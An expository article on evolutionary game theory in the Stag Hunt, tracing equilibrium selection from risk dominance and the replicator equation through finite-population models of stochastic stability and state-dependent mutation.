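# Evolutionary game theory in finite populations: how selection favours coordination in the Stag Hunt

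## The Stag Hunt and the theory of infinite populations, 1973–1988

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of populations in which the success of a behaviour depends on how many others share it. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain how animals fight. Economists and philosophers later applied it to conventions, social norms and other things that people learn from one another. The individuals in these models need not reason. Each has a strategy and receives a payoff from interacting with others. In biology the payoff represents offspring, and in social applications it represents how readily others copy the strategy. In both cases, strategies with higher payoffs spread. This process is called selection.

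The earliest models assume a population so large that luck averages out. Later models assume a finite number of individuals, N, so luck can matter a great deal. For example, a poor strategy may spread for a while because its few carriers happened to do well. The two kinds of model differ most in games with more than one stable outcome. The Stag Hunt is a simple example, with one outcome that is safe and another that is better but requires trust.

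### The game

Jean-Jacques Rousseau told the story of the Stag Hunt in passing in his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). A group of men hunting a deer can succeed only if each keeps to his post. If a hare comes within reach of one of them, he will chase it with little thought for the companions who lose their prey. In *The Stag Hunt*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, Skyrms (2001) pointed out that Rousseau gives no value for a hare or for a share of the deer, and no odds that hunters who all stay at their posts will kill the deer.

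The modern game fills the gaps with the simplest possible assumptions. There are two hunters, and each chooses Stag or Hare without knowing the other's choice. A stag takes two hunters. A hare takes one, and the other hunter's choice makes no difference to the catch. Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, values a stag at 10 units, which the two hunters split, and a hare at 3. If the value of the hare is left free and written h, the payoffs to the hunter choosing the row are these:

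| | Other hunter plays Stag | Other hunter plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | a = 5 | b = 0 |
| **Hare** | c = h | d = h |

The running example uses h = 1, 2 and 3. More generally, a game is a Stag Hunt if a > c ≥ d > b. The condition c ≥ d allows a variant, which Skyrms also admits, in which a hare hunter does slightly better when the other hunter hunts stag and so does not compete for hares.

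A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone. All-Stag and all-Hare are both Nash equilibria for any h between 0 and 5. If both hunters play Stag, each gets 5, and a hunter who switched to Hare would get only h. If both play Hare, each gets h, and a hunter who switched to Stag would get 0.

In the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, cooperation is the best reply to cooperation, but a player who doubts that the other will cooperate may defect.

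Situations with this structure are common. Skyrms finds two examples in David Hume, a pair of rowers who get nowhere unless both pull and neighbours who want to drain a shared meadow. He also shows that repeating a Prisoner's Dilemma can turn it into a Stag Hunt. In his example, the payoffs in each round are 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 4 for defecting against a cooperator and 1 for cooperating against a defector. After each round there is a 0.6 chance of another, so the game lasts 2.5 rounds on average. One strategy always defects. The other, Trigger, cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for good. Two Trigger players expect a total of 7.5 each, and two constant defectors expect 5. When the two types meet, the defector expects 7 and the Trigger player 4. So a = 7.5, b = 4, c = 7 and d = 5, which satisfies the definition of a Stag Hunt. Repetition makes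 cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Game theorists looked for principled ways to choose between the two equilibria. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out the two standard criteria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988).

The payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one that pays everyone more. In the running example that is always all-Stag, since 5 exceeds h.

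The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose strategy does better against an opponent who is equally likely to play Stag or Hare. Against this opponent, Stag earns an average of (a + b)/2 and Hare earns (c + d)/2, so Stag is risk-dominant if a + b > c + d. In the running example, Stag earns an average of 2.5 and Hare earns h, so Stag is risk-dominant for h = 1 and h = 2, and Hare is risk-dominant for h = 3.

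The condition a + b > c + d can be rearranged as a − c > d − b. The left side is what a hunter loses by deserting all-Stag alone, and the right side is what a hunter loses by deserting all-Hare alone. The risk-dominant equilibrium is therefore the one where a lone deserter loses more. For h = 2 the two losses are 3 and 2, and for h = 3 they are 2 and 3.

The even odds in this definition are a convention, and it is useful to know what happens at other odds. If the other hunter plays Stag with probability x, Stag earns ax + b(1 − x) and Hare earns cx + d(1 − x). The two are equal at

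x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d).

Stag earns more than Hare when x is above x*, and less when x is below it. In the running example, Stag earns 5x and Hare earns h, so x* = h/5. Stag is risk-dominant exactly when x* is below one half.

| Value of a hare, h | x* | Stag against even odds | Hare against even odds | Risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1 | Stag |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2 | Stag |
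| 3 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 3 | Hare |

In Skyrms's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, x* = 1/1.5, or two thirds, so constant defection is risk-dominant. Cooperation becomes risk-dominant once the chance of another round exceeds two thirds.

The two criteria agree for h = 1 and h = 2 but conflict for h = 3. Theorists who assume ideally rational players have not settled which criterion should take priority. Harsanyi and Selten chose payoff dominance in 1988, but Harsanyi switched to risk dominance in a 1995 paper. Evolutionary game theorists study where a population ends up if hunters simply breed or imitate, rather than what a rational hunter should expect.

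### Evolutionarily stable strategies

The first tool for answering that question came from a puzzle about animal fights. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks crash antlers but do not strike at an exposed flank. The usual explanation was that restraint is good for the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) doubted that selection between groups was strong enough to produce such restraint, and asked whether it could benefit the individual. To answer this, they introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS. Roughly, a strategy is an ESS if, once most of a population has adopted it, no mutant strategy would have higher reproductive fitness.

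Formally, a strategy I is an ESS if it meets two conditions. Against an opponent playing I, no alternative J may earn more than I does. If some J earns the same, I must earn more than J does against an opponent playing J. Maynard Smith and Price added the second condition because a mutant that does exactly as well as everyone else can become more common by genetic drift (random fluctuation in numbers) until mutants often meet each other. The theory therefore included drift from the start, but only for cases where two strategies tie.

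To apply the definition, one assumes a population of a single type and compares what each type would earn in it. Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 fights for each pairing of five fighting styles. In a population of "Hawks", which always fight dangerously, a Hawk earned an average of −19.5, while a "Mouse", which flees at the first dangerous move, earned 19.5. Mouse would therefore invade, so Hawk is not an ESS.

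In the Stag Hunt, the same check compares each strategy with a mutant playing the other. In a population of stag hunters, Stag earns 5 and a mutant playing Hare earns h. In a population of hare hunters, Hare earns h and a mutant playing Stag earns 0. The resident strategy earns strictly more than the mutant in both cases, so both strategies are evolutionarily stable. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, had noted that a game may have more than one ESS, and that the initial composition of the population then determines which one it reaches.

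This kind of stability holds only against a small share of mutants, and in the Stag Hunt the limit depends on x*. Hare hunters resist any invasion that leaves the share of Stag players below x*, which is why x* is also called the invasion barrier. For h = 1, stag hunters could invade if they made up a quarter of the population; for h = 3, they would need more than 60 per cent. Stag hunters can resist any share of Hare players below 1 − x*. The label "ESS" applies to both strategies and does not show these differences.

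### The replicator equation

The ESS concept implies that a population near all-Hare will stay there, but it does not describe how a mixed population changes over time. Taylor and Jonker (1978) modelled this change in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. They assumed that the fitter a strategy is now, the more common it will be later, either because individuals tend to switch to strategies that are doing well or because fitter parents have more offspring, who inherit their strategy.

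Here is their derivation for hunters. Let S be the number of Stag players and H the number of Hare players, and let x = S/(S + H) be the share playing Stag. Pairs form at random, so in a very large population a Stag player meets another with probability x. The average payoffs are

- 5x for Stag,
- h for Hare.

Now suppose each group grows at a rate equal to its payoff, so that dS/dt = 5x·S and dH/dt = h·H. The whole population then grows at the average rate, 5x·x + h(1 − x). The share x rises or falls according to whether Stag players grow faster or slower than that average, and differentiating S/(S + H) gives

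dx/dt = x[5x − (5x·x + h(1 − x))].

The bracket simplifies to (1 − x)(5x − h), and the result is the replicator equation for the running example:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(5x − h).

With h = 3, this is the equation Miękisz obtains for his version of the game. The factor 5x − h is the payoff advantage of Stag. Under imitation, the factor x(1 − x) is the probability that a randomly chosen player holds one given strategy and the player he might copy holds the other. When nearly everyone plays the same strategy, such meetings are rare and change is slow.

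The population stops changing where the right-hand side is zero, at x = 0, x = 1 and x* = h/5. Between 0 and x*, the last factor is negative and the share of Stag players falls towards 0. Between x* and 1, it is positive and the share rises towards 1. If h = 3, for example, x* is 0.6, so a population that starts with 59 per cent Stag players ends with none, and one that starts with 61 per cent ends with only Stag players. The set of starting points that lead to an equilibrium is called its basin of attraction. The basin of all-Hare is the range below x*, and the basin of all-Stag is the range above it.

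The equation also gives the rate at which the population returns to each equilibrium after a small disturbance. Close to x = 0 it is approximately dx/dt = −hx, so a small group of stag hunters shrinks like e^(−ht). Close to x = 1, a small group of hare hunters shrinks like e^(−(5 − h)t). At x* the slope is h(1 − h/5), which is positive, so any small deviation grows. The two rates of decay, h and 5 − h, are the losses, described above, from deserting each equilibrium. In this game, then, the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin, and the population also returns to it faster. A population that starts half and half goes to the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is all-Stag for h = 1 and 2 and all-Hare for h = 3.

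Taylor and Jonker proved that, apart from degenerate cases, an ESS is always a stable state of the continuous equation. The converse can fail when there are three or more strategies, and they constructed a three-strategy game with a stable mixture that is not an ESS. With two strategies the notions coincide, so the static and dynamic theories give the same result for the Stag Hunt.

### What the equation cannot decide

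Under the replicator equation, all-Stag and all-Hare are both stable, and the starting share of Stag players determines which one the population reaches. The sizes of the two basins of attraction don't give the probability of each outcome, because nothing in the theory makes all starting shares equally likely. If they were, the population would reach all-Stag in 80 per cent of cases for h = 1, 60 per cent for h = 2 and 40 per cent for h = 3. For many of the questions people bring to the Stag Hunt, however, the start is known. Skyrms uses the game as a model of the social contract, with all-Hare as the state of nature, which is outside the all-Stag basin even for h = 1. He concludes that a population can't get from there to all-Stag under the replicator equation, and he notes that the same reasoning covers a large class of adaptive processes.

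Three features of the equation account for this, and all three change when the population is finite.

Strength of selection has no effect on the destination. Suppose the hunt is a minor part of life, so that an individual's growth rate is 1 − w + w × payoff, where w lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the game matters. The constant 1 − w is the same for everyone and cancels, leaving

dx/dt = w·x(1 − x)(5x − h).

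With w = 0.01, the population follows the same path to the same end point as with w = 1 but takes a hundred times as long, because w changes only the time scale.

The derivation began with numbers of hunters and ended with a share, so population size dropped out. This is justified in large populations because individual accidents usually average out and the totals change smoothly, as Szabó and Fáth explain in their review of the field, *Evolutionary games on graphs*. The justification fails for ten hunters, and in small groups the payoffs are wrong too. In a group of four with h = 1, a single stag hunter has a share of 0.25, above the barrier of 0.2, and the formula 5x gives him a payoff of 1.25, more than a hare hunter gets. But he has nobody to hunt with and earns 0. The formula counts him as one of his own possible partners, an error that is negligible among a million hunters but here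 reverses which hunter earns more.

In an infinite population, the strategy of a single stag hunter among hare hunters always dies out. One individual is a vanishing share of the population, far below any barrier, so he earns almost nothing while those around him earn h. This happens even when h = 1, where Stag is risk-dominant and a population of stag hunters would earn five times as much as one of hare hunters.

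In a finite population this certainty disappears. Suppose there are ten hunters, h = 1, and one of them takes up Stag. His payoff is poor, but if payoffs only partly determine who reproduces or whom others copy, Stag may still spread by chance. With two stag hunters, each meets the other in one encounter out of nine and earns 5/9 on average, still less than 1. With three, each earns 10/9, so selection favours Stag. Chance therefore only has to raise the number of stag hunters from one to three, whereas in a population of a thousand it would have to raise it to 201.

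A strategy reaches fixation when its carriers make up the whole population. The fixation probability, ρ, is the chance that a single mutant's descendants or imitators get that far. If strategies made no difference to success, each of the N individuals would be equally likely to found the line that eventually fills the population, so a neutral mutant has ρ = 1/N. If a single stag hunter's ρ is greater than 1/N, selection favours the takeover as a whole, even though it opposes the first steps.

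Without mutation, fixation is permanent. But offspring sometimes differ from their parents, and people make mistakes or experiment, all of which count as mutation here. With recurrent mutation, a finite population never settles permanently in one state. It may stay near all-Hare for a very long time, cross to all-Stag through a run of lucky events, and later cross back. In the long run, the share of time it spends in each state approaches a fixed value that does not depend on where the population began. These shares make up the stationary distribution. Random mistakes can therefore select an equilibrium, whereas the replicator equation only shows that there are two. Finite-population models of the Stag Hunt thus address both how likely one mutant is to take over and where a population with recurrent mutation spends its time.

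## Rare mistakes and long-run selection in finite populations, 1988–1993

### Spite in small populations

In a small population, unlike an infinite one, one hunter's choice affects other players' average payoffs, so a player can get ahead by making others worse off. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, redefined the ESS to allow for this.

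Suppose z of N individuals play Stag. Since nobody hunts with himself, a Stag player has z − 1 Stag players and N − z Hare players as possible partners. A Hare player has z Stag players and N − z − 1 Hare players. If everyone meets everyone else equally often, the average payoffs are

- [(z − 1)a + (N − z)b]/(N − 1) for Stag,
- [zc + (N − z − 1)d]/(N − 1) for Hare.

In the running example, these come to 5(z − 1)/(N − 1) and h.

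With three stag hunters and h = 3, each earns 5. If one switches to Hare, his payoff falls to 3, but the other two now have a Stag partner only half the time and earn 2.5 each. Hare spreads because selection depends on relative payoff, and the hunter who switched earns more than the others even though he lowered his own payoff. All-Stag is therefore unstable with three hunters, even though Stag is an ESS in an infinite population. With four hunters, the three who stay with Stag earn 3.33 each, more than the one who switches, so all-Stag is stable.

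Schaffer described ESS behaviour in a finite population as "spiteful", because a player acts to lower competitors' payoffs as well as to raise his own. This spite is stronger in smaller populations. In the Stag Hunt, it favours Hare. A hunter who switches to Hare when everyone else hunts stag deprives the others of a partner. Switching to Stag when everyone else hunts hare does not affect the others' payoffs, because a hare is worth h whatever anyone else does.

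The effect usually fades as the population grows. Schaffer found that in the Hawk–Dove game, in which two animals contest a resource and each either fights or gives way, the stable strategy fights more often in small populations, but the difference tends to zero as N increases. Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, found exceptions in games where a mutant does exactly as well against the residents as they do against each other. In one of his examples, one or two mutants earn more than the residents in a finite population of any size. The Stag Hunt has no such tie, so its two ESSs resist small numbers of mutants once N is large enough.

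Schaffer and Neill both assumed that the strategy with the higher payoff always spreads. Their analysis therefore shows which states can resist a few mutants, but a population with two such states could stay in either one forever.

### Shocks to the whole population

*Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Foster and Young, 1990) gave a way to choose between the Stag Hunt's two equilibria. An ESS survives a single small disturbance, after which the population has time to recover. But real populations face disturbances all the time, and several in the same direction can push a population from one basin of attraction into the other. Foster and Young therefore asked where the population spends its time in the long run. A state is stochastically stable if its share of that time does not fall to zero as the disturbances become vanishingly small.

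They added random noise directly to the replicator equation. The simplest version for the running example is

dx = x(1 − x)(5x − h)dt + σdW.

The first term is the replicator equation from before. The second adds independent random pushes, up or down, whose size depends on σ. Suppose that σ is the same at every x and that the share of Stag players is reflected back whenever a push would take it below 0 or above 1.

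For a process of this kind, there is a formula for the long-run distribution. Let U(x) be the integral of x(1 − x)(5x − h) from 0 to x. The population then spends time near x in proportion to e^(2U(x)/σ²). As σ shrinks, the exponent magnifies even small differences in U, and almost all the time goes to the point where U is highest. The only candidates are the two stable states, where

- U(0) = 0,
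- U(1) = 5/12 − h/6.

All-Stag is therefore stochastically stable if h is below 2.5, and all-Hare if h is above 2.5. Risk dominance also switches from Stag to Hare at h = 2.5. With general payoffs, U(1) is (a + b − c − d)/12, so the two thresholds coincide for other payoffs too.

The same function measures how hard it is to leave each state. For h = 2, U drops by about 0.043 from all-Hare to the invasion barrier at x = 0.4, and by 0.126 from all-Stag to the barrier. Noise has to push the population to the barrier against selection before selection can carry it to the other state. The expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the drop, so for small σ the population stays at all-Stag far longer than at all-Hare.

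These calculations depend on the form of the noise. Drew Fudenberg and Christopher Harris proposed a different version in 1992, which *Long-Run Analysis of the Stochastic Replicator Dynamics* (2012) sets out. They applied the shocks to each strategy's growth rate and derived the shares from those rates. The random term in their equation contains the factor x(1 − x), so it shrinks as the population approaches either unanimous state, where it would need to be strong enough to start an escape.

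In both models the shocks hit the whole population, as a hard winter might. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, explains that they had to because independent mistakes by individuals can move a population only if it is finite.

### Ten students and two computers

Kandori, Mailath and Rob built a model of that kind in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993). It has a fixed population of N players, who meet at random in each period, and it makes three assumptions about their behaviour.

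- Inertia: not everyone needs to react at once. Some players may keep an inferior strategy for a while.
- Myopia: those who do react move towards the strategy that is earning more at present. They do not try to predict what others will do next.
- Mutation: after this adjustment, each player independently switches strategy with a small probability ε. This also covers a newcomer who replaces a departing player and knows nothing about the game.

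The chance of a mutation is the same in every state and for every strategy, an assumption that later critics disputed.

To illustrate the model, Kandori and colleagues imagined ten students in a dormitory who each use one of two incompatible computer systems. Two students who meet get 2 each if both have the better system, 1 each if both have the worse one, and nothing if their systems differ. This is a coordination game but not a Stag Hunt, since neither system is a safe choice. If z students have the better system, they get 2(z − 1)/9 each on average, and the others get (9 − z)/9. Users of the better system get more if z is at least 4.

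Without mutations, ten students all end up with the better system if at least four of them start with it, and otherwise they all end up with the worse one. Mutations can move the dormitory between these two outcomes. When everyone has the worse system, four simultaneous mutations are enough to make the better one more profitable, and the remaining students then switch too. To move the dormitory back, seven students must switch before the worse system becomes more profitable.

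Suppose, for simplicity, that all the students adjust at once. At the start of each period's mutations they then all have the same system, and only two probabilities matter. Let p be the chance of at least four mutations among ten students, which is the chance of leaving the worse system, and let q be the chance of at least seven, which is the chance of leaving the better one. In the long run, moves in the two directions must be equally frequent, so the better system's share of the time is

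p/(p + q).

For small ε, p is roughly 210ε⁴, because there are 210 ways to choose four students out of ten. By the same reasoning, q is roughly 120ε⁷. The ratio q/p is about 0.57ε³, which tends to zero with ε. All-better is therefore the only stochastically stable state. This result depends only on the exponents, 4 and 7.

### Counting mutations in the Stag Hunt

The same count works for hunters. Stag earns more than Hare in the running example when 5(z − 1)/(N − 1) exceeds h, or

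z > 1 + h(N − 1)/5.

With ten hunters, this gives the following numbers:

| Value of a hare, h | Mutations needed to leave all-Hare | Mutations needed to leave all-Stag | Long-run outcome as ε → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | all-Stag |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | all-Stag |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | all-Hare |

For h = 2, the two numbers differ by only one, so the population clearly favours all-Stag only when mutations are rare. If everyone adjusts at once, the population spends about 92 per cent of the time in all-Stag at a mutation rate of 0.1 and about 99 per cent at 0.01.

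If adjustment is slower, the population passes through many mixed states, and comparing two probabilities is no longer enough. Kandori and colleagues handled this with trees, a method that the mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell had developed for systems with small noise. Each state from z = 0 to z = N is a point, and one point is chosen as the root. A tree is a set of arrows, one leaving each of the other points, such that following the arrows from any point leads to the root. Each tree has a product, found by multiplying the transition probabilities along its arrows. The share of time that the process spends at the root is proportional to the sum of these products over all trees with that root.

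For small ε, most of the terms don't matter. A transition that needs k mutations has a probability of order ε^k, and one that follows the direction of selection needs none. Each tree's term therefore depends mainly on the total number of mutations along its arrows. As ε approaches zero, the process spends almost all its time in the state at the root of the tree with the fewest mutations.

With ten hunters and h = 2, selection alone takes every state with five or more stag hunters to all-Stag, and every state with one to four to all-Hare. A tree rooted at all-Stag therefore needs only five mutations, for the arrow out of all-Hare. A tree rooted at all-Hare needs six, for the arrow out of all-Stag. A tree rooted at a mixed state needs arrows out of both all-Hare and all-Stag, which together require at least six mutations. The tree rooted at all-Stag thus needs the fewest mutations.

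Spreading the mutations over several periods does not reduce the number needed. If three hunters switch from Hare to Stag in one period, selection reduces their number before the next, and more mutations must make up the loss. The speed of adjustment therefore affects how long the population takes to move, but not which transitions need more mutations than others.

Theorem 3 of the paper gives the general result. It applies to any coordination game with two strategies and to any adjustment process in which the better-paid strategy gains players. As mutations become vanishingly rare, the population spends all its time at all-Stag if

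a(N − 2) + bN > cN + d(N − 2),

and at all-Hare if the inequality is reversed. The two sides are proportional to the average payoffs of Stag and Hare when exactly half the population plays each. If Stag earns more at the halfway point, its basin of attraction covers more than half of the states, and leaving it takes more mutations.

As N grows, the condition approaches a + b > c + d, the definition of risk dominance. Kandori and colleagues thus reached Harsanyi and Selten's criterion without assuming that players reason about risk. Payoff dominance has no independent effect on which equilibrium is selected. The better computer wins because both systems have the same worst payoff, zero, which makes the higher-paying equilibrium risk-dominant too. Stag and Hare have different worst payoffs, 0 and h, so the two criteria can conflict. Mailath's survey gives an example in which workers choose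 between high and low effort, with the same payoffs as the running example for h = 3. In the long run they nearly always choose low effort, although everyone would earn more if they all worked hard.

### When the population is small

For finite N, the condition in Theorem 3 is stricter for Stag than risk dominance. Rearranged, it is N(a + b − c − d) > 2(a − d). The right-hand side is positive in any Stag Hunt, so it is not enough for Stag to be risk-dominant: N must also be large enough. In the running example, this means

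N > 2(5 − h)/(5 − 2h)

for h below 2.5. If h = 1, N must be above 2.67. If h = 2, it must be above 6. If h = 2.4, where Stag is only just risk-dominant, it must be above 26. For h = 3, no population size leads to all-Stag.

When h = 2 and there are four hunters, leaving all-Hare takes three mutations and leaving all-Stag takes two, so the long-run outcome is all-Hare. With six hunters, the two counts are equal. With eight, leaving all-Hare takes four mutations and leaving all-Stag takes five, so the long-run outcome is all-Stag. Because only whole hunters can switch, the counts are also tied with seven or nine hunters, and the population spends part of its time in each state. From ten hunters upwards, all-Stag is always selected.

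The bias against Stag in small groups is a form of Schaffer's spite. Players in this model compare what Stag players and Hare players currently earn. When a hunter switches to Hare, he reduces the earnings of the remaining stag hunters, which makes Hare look better by comparison. Sandholm and Pauzner (1997), in *Evolution, Population Growth, and History Dependence*, point out that comparing payoffs this way can lead a small population to settle on a strategy that is worse whatever the others do. In their model, each player instead asks what he would earn if he alone switched. With four hunters and h = 2, two mutations would then be enough to move the population in either direction, and Hare would lose its advantage.

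### How long the long run is

Kandori and colleagues also calculated how long a population takes to leave the worse equilibrium, which the stationary distribution does not show. They used the computer game, in which the better equilibrium has a payoff of 2 and the worse one a payoff of 1. They set the mutation rate at 0.1, so one student in ten switches at random in each period, which is a high rate for a theory about rare mistakes. Leaving the worse equilibrium then takes an average of 78 periods with 10 students, 420 with 20 and 54,000 with 40.

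These figures are easy to check when everyone adjusts at once, since the average wait is one divided by the chance that enough students switch in the same period. The same calculation gives the time needed to leave the better equilibrium:

| Number of students | Mutations needed to leave the worse equilibrium | Average wait, in periods | Mutations needed to leave the better equilibrium | Average wait, in periods |
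|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 78 | 7 | 110,000 |
| 20 | 7 | 420 | 14 | 4.6 billion |
| 40 | 14 | 54,000 | 27 | 3 × 10¹⁷ |

(With 20 students, the two systems pay the same if exactly seven have the better one. The table counts this tie in favour of the better system.)

The gap between the two waiting times widens quickly as the population grows, so selection for the better equilibrium becomes stronger. But the shorter wait grows quickly too. A population of 40 that starts at the worse equilibrium will probably stay there for tens of thousands of periods. Lowering the mutation rate also strengthens selection and lengthens the wait. At a rate of 0.01, ten students need about 500,000 periods to leave the worse equilibrium, compared with 78 at a rate of 0.1.

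Because of this, Kandori and colleagues suggested that their model applies best to small populations. Sandholm and Pauzner found this restriction awkward because the model assumes anonymous players who only react to current payoffs, which suits large populations better. People in a small group can recognise one another and may think about how their choices will influence the rest. Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that the waits are much shorter if people interact only with neighbours.

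Mailath explains that the theory lets time go to infinity before it lets the mutation rate go to zero, which is why the starting point does not affect the long-run prediction. But over any fixed period, a low enough mutation rate makes it nearly certain that the population never leaves the basin where it began. The replicator equation is then the better guide, because it predicts that the outcome depends on the starting point.

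Sandholm and Pauzner showed that history can matter even over infinite time if the population grows. Each increase in N makes a large enough set of simultaneous mutations less likely. Growth as slow as the logarithm of time is enough to make the total chance of further switches so small that one equilibrium eventually prevails for good. As the mutation rate goes to zero, the probability that the population settles on the equilibrium in whose basin it started approaches one. Stag hunters who are few at first but already above the barrier could then establish a lasting convention, even where Hare is risk-dominant. Sandholm and Pauzner also concluded that in populations of fixed size, history should matter unless the time span is more than exponentially greater than the number of players.

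### Conventions learned from samples of the past

Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, reached a similar result using a different account of learning. In his model, players ask how people have played the game recently, rather than observing current payoffs, and choose the best reply to what they hear.

The game has a separate group of players for each role, and one player from each group takes part in each round. Before choosing, a player looks at k of the last m rounds, picked at random. He takes the frequency of each choice in this sample as the probability that his opponent will make it. If everyone has played the same equilibrium in all m rounds, every sample contains only that equilibrium and every player continues with it. Young calls this a convention. The Stag Hunt has two conventions, all-Stag and all-Hare.

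Without mistakes, play in a coordination game eventually settles into one of the conventions, provided that the samples are incomplete. Bokrantz (2010), in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, shows how complete samples can prevent this in a game where two players do well only if exactly one of them yields. If both know the whole record and have always made the same choice, they will draw the same conclusion from it in every round, so they will always both yield or both refuse. With partial samples, they may see different rounds and make different choices, which is how coordination can start. Much of the later literature assumes that players see at most half of the remembered rounds. Holdahl and van den Nouweland (2024), in *Minimally incomplete sampling and convergence of adaptive play in 2×2 games*, proved that in coordination games with two strategies for each player, leaving out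 any part of the record is enough for play to settle into a convention.

Young then let players occasionally make mistakes, and counted how many it takes to overturn each convention. Suppose that hunters look at eight past rounds and that h = 2. A hunter chooses Stag if his sample contains at least four Stag choices, since the expected payoff from Stag is then at least 5 × 4/8 = 2.5, which exceeds h. Otherwise he chooses Hare. Starting from all-Hare, four mistakes by players in one role are enough. Players in the other role may happen to sample all four and reply with Stag, and if this continues for several rounds, players in the first role will see those replies and switch to Stag too. Starting from all-Stag, it takes five mistakes. For h = 3, it takes five mistakes to overturn all-Hare and four to overturn all-Stag, so Stag becomes the easier convention to overturn.

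In two-strategy coordination games, Young's theory agrees with that of Kandori and colleagues on the main point: as mistakes become rare, the population nearly always plays the risk-dominant equilibrium. The theories differ on population size. In Young's model, the outcome depends on how many mistakes fit into a sample, and, as Sandholm and Pauzner note, the number of people in each group is irrelevant. A small village and a large city with the same sampling habits would therefore have the same conventions in the long run. Spite also has no role, because each player works out his own best reply without comparing his earnings with anyone else's.

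Young also found that stochastic stability and risk dominance can differ in games with more strategies or players. Even with two strategies, the result depends on how players sample past rounds. Bokrantz describes a variant, published by Sjaak Hurkens in 1995, in which a player may draw the same round more than once. A single mistake can then fill a player's whole sample and lead that player to abandon the convention. Because one mistake is enough to move the population in either direction, it spends a positive share of its time in each of all-Stag and all-Hare even as mistakes become rare, whichever is risk-dominant.

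## Whether the learning rule changes the result, 1993–2018

Kandori, Mailath and Rob assumed that every hunter is equally likely to switch by mistake in every state of the population, that a hunter's payoff averages over all possible partners, and that the better-paid strategy always gains players. Later models dropped these assumptions one at a time, and several reached a different equilibrium. Most of the disagreement concerns games like h = 3, where payoff dominance favours Stag and risk dominance favours Hare. With ten hunters, leaving all-Hare takes seven simultaneous mistakes and leaving all-Stag takes only four, so rare and uniform mistakes lead to all-Hare.

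### Mistakes that depend on the state

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, argued that mutation rates should differ between states because people who are doing well have little reason to experiment. When everyone hunts stag, everyone earns the highest payoff in the game, while hare hunters might try Stag in the hope of earning more. Experience may also reduce experimentation, and complicated situations may cause more errors.

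Suppose that the mutation rate is ε wherever Hare pays better, and ε^α, with α above 1, wherever Stag pays better. With ten hunters and h = 3, the chance of leaving all-Hare in one period is roughly 120ε⁷, and the chance of leaving all-Stag is roughly 210ε^(4α). As ε approaches zero, the population spends all its time at all-Stag if α is above 7/4, or 1.75. In a large population of N hunters, the numbers of mutations needed to leave all-Hare and all-Stag approach 0.6N and 0.4N, so the threshold falls to 3/2. Bergin and Lipman found the same threshold in a game that also has an invasion barrier of 0.6.

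State-dependent mutation can have a large effect at ordinary mutation rates. If everyone adjusts at once, and hunters experiment 10 per cent of the time at all-Hare but only 1 per cent at all-Stag, the population spends about 82 per cent of its time at all-Stag. That share falls to less than 0.1 per cent if they experiment 10 per cent of the time in both states.

Bergin and Lipman's theorem is more general. Without mutations, a population stays at whichever equilibrium it reaches, so any division of probability between all-Stag and all-Hare is a possible long-run distribution. They proved that every such division can be reached by some choice of vanishing mutation rates. Rare mutations therefore select an equilibrium only if something restricts how their rates vary.

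One sufficient restriction is that the rates differ by a constant factor. If hunters at all-Stag always experiment a tenth as often as hunters at all-Hare, the chances of leaving become 120ε⁷ for all-Hare and 0.021ε⁴ for all-Stag. The exponents are unchanged, so all-Hare still wins as ε approaches zero. At ε = 0.1, however, the rates are again 10 per cent at all-Hare and 1 per cent at all-Stag, and the group still spends 82 per cent of its time at all-Stag. All-Hare takes the larger share only once ε falls below about 0.06. Applying the theory to a real group therefore requires knowing the actual rates as well as the limit.

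*How Noise Matters* (Blume, 1994) shows that symmetric noise always selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in large enough populations as the noise disappears. In the model, one player revises at a time, and the odds of choosing Stag depend on its current payoff advantage over Hare. The noise is symmetric if an advantage of a given size sways the player equally whether it favours Stag or Hare.

The running example shows why. For h = 3, Stag's advantage, 5x − 3, rises from −3 when everyone plays Hare to 2 when everyone plays Stag. The long-run outcome depends on the total pull towards each strategy over this range. The pulls cancel between −2 and 2, leaving the stretch from −3 to −2, where Hare is ahead. For h = 2, the range is −2 to 3, and the remaining stretch favours Stag. The argument covers uniform mistakes, which are one kind of symmetric noise, and also players who err less often when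 more is at stake. Blume also proved the converse: if noise of this type is not symmetric, it selects the other equilibrium in some coordination game.

Van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, gave a different reply by explaining where mistakes come from. They assumed that players can avoid mistakes by taking care, but that care takes effort and perfect care would take an impossible amount. Players therefore take more care when a mistake would reduce their payoff more. For h = 3, a player who switches alone loses 2 from all-Stag and 3 from all-Hare, so mistakes should be rarer at all-Hare. This makes all-Hare, the risk-dominant equilibrium, even harder to leave.

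In one version of their model, a player who slips chooses at random, so the expected loss L is 1 at all-Stag and 1.5 at all-Hare. The cost of keeping the mistake probability down to ε is δ(ε − ln ε), where δ measures how burdensome care is. Minimising εL + δ(ε − ln ε) gives

ε = δ/(δ + L).

As δ approaches zero, mistakes at all-Stag become one and a half times as common as mistakes at all-Hare. The original prediction still holds because the difference is only a constant factor. Van Damme and Weibull showed that mistake probabilities fall at the same rate for a wide class of cost functions.

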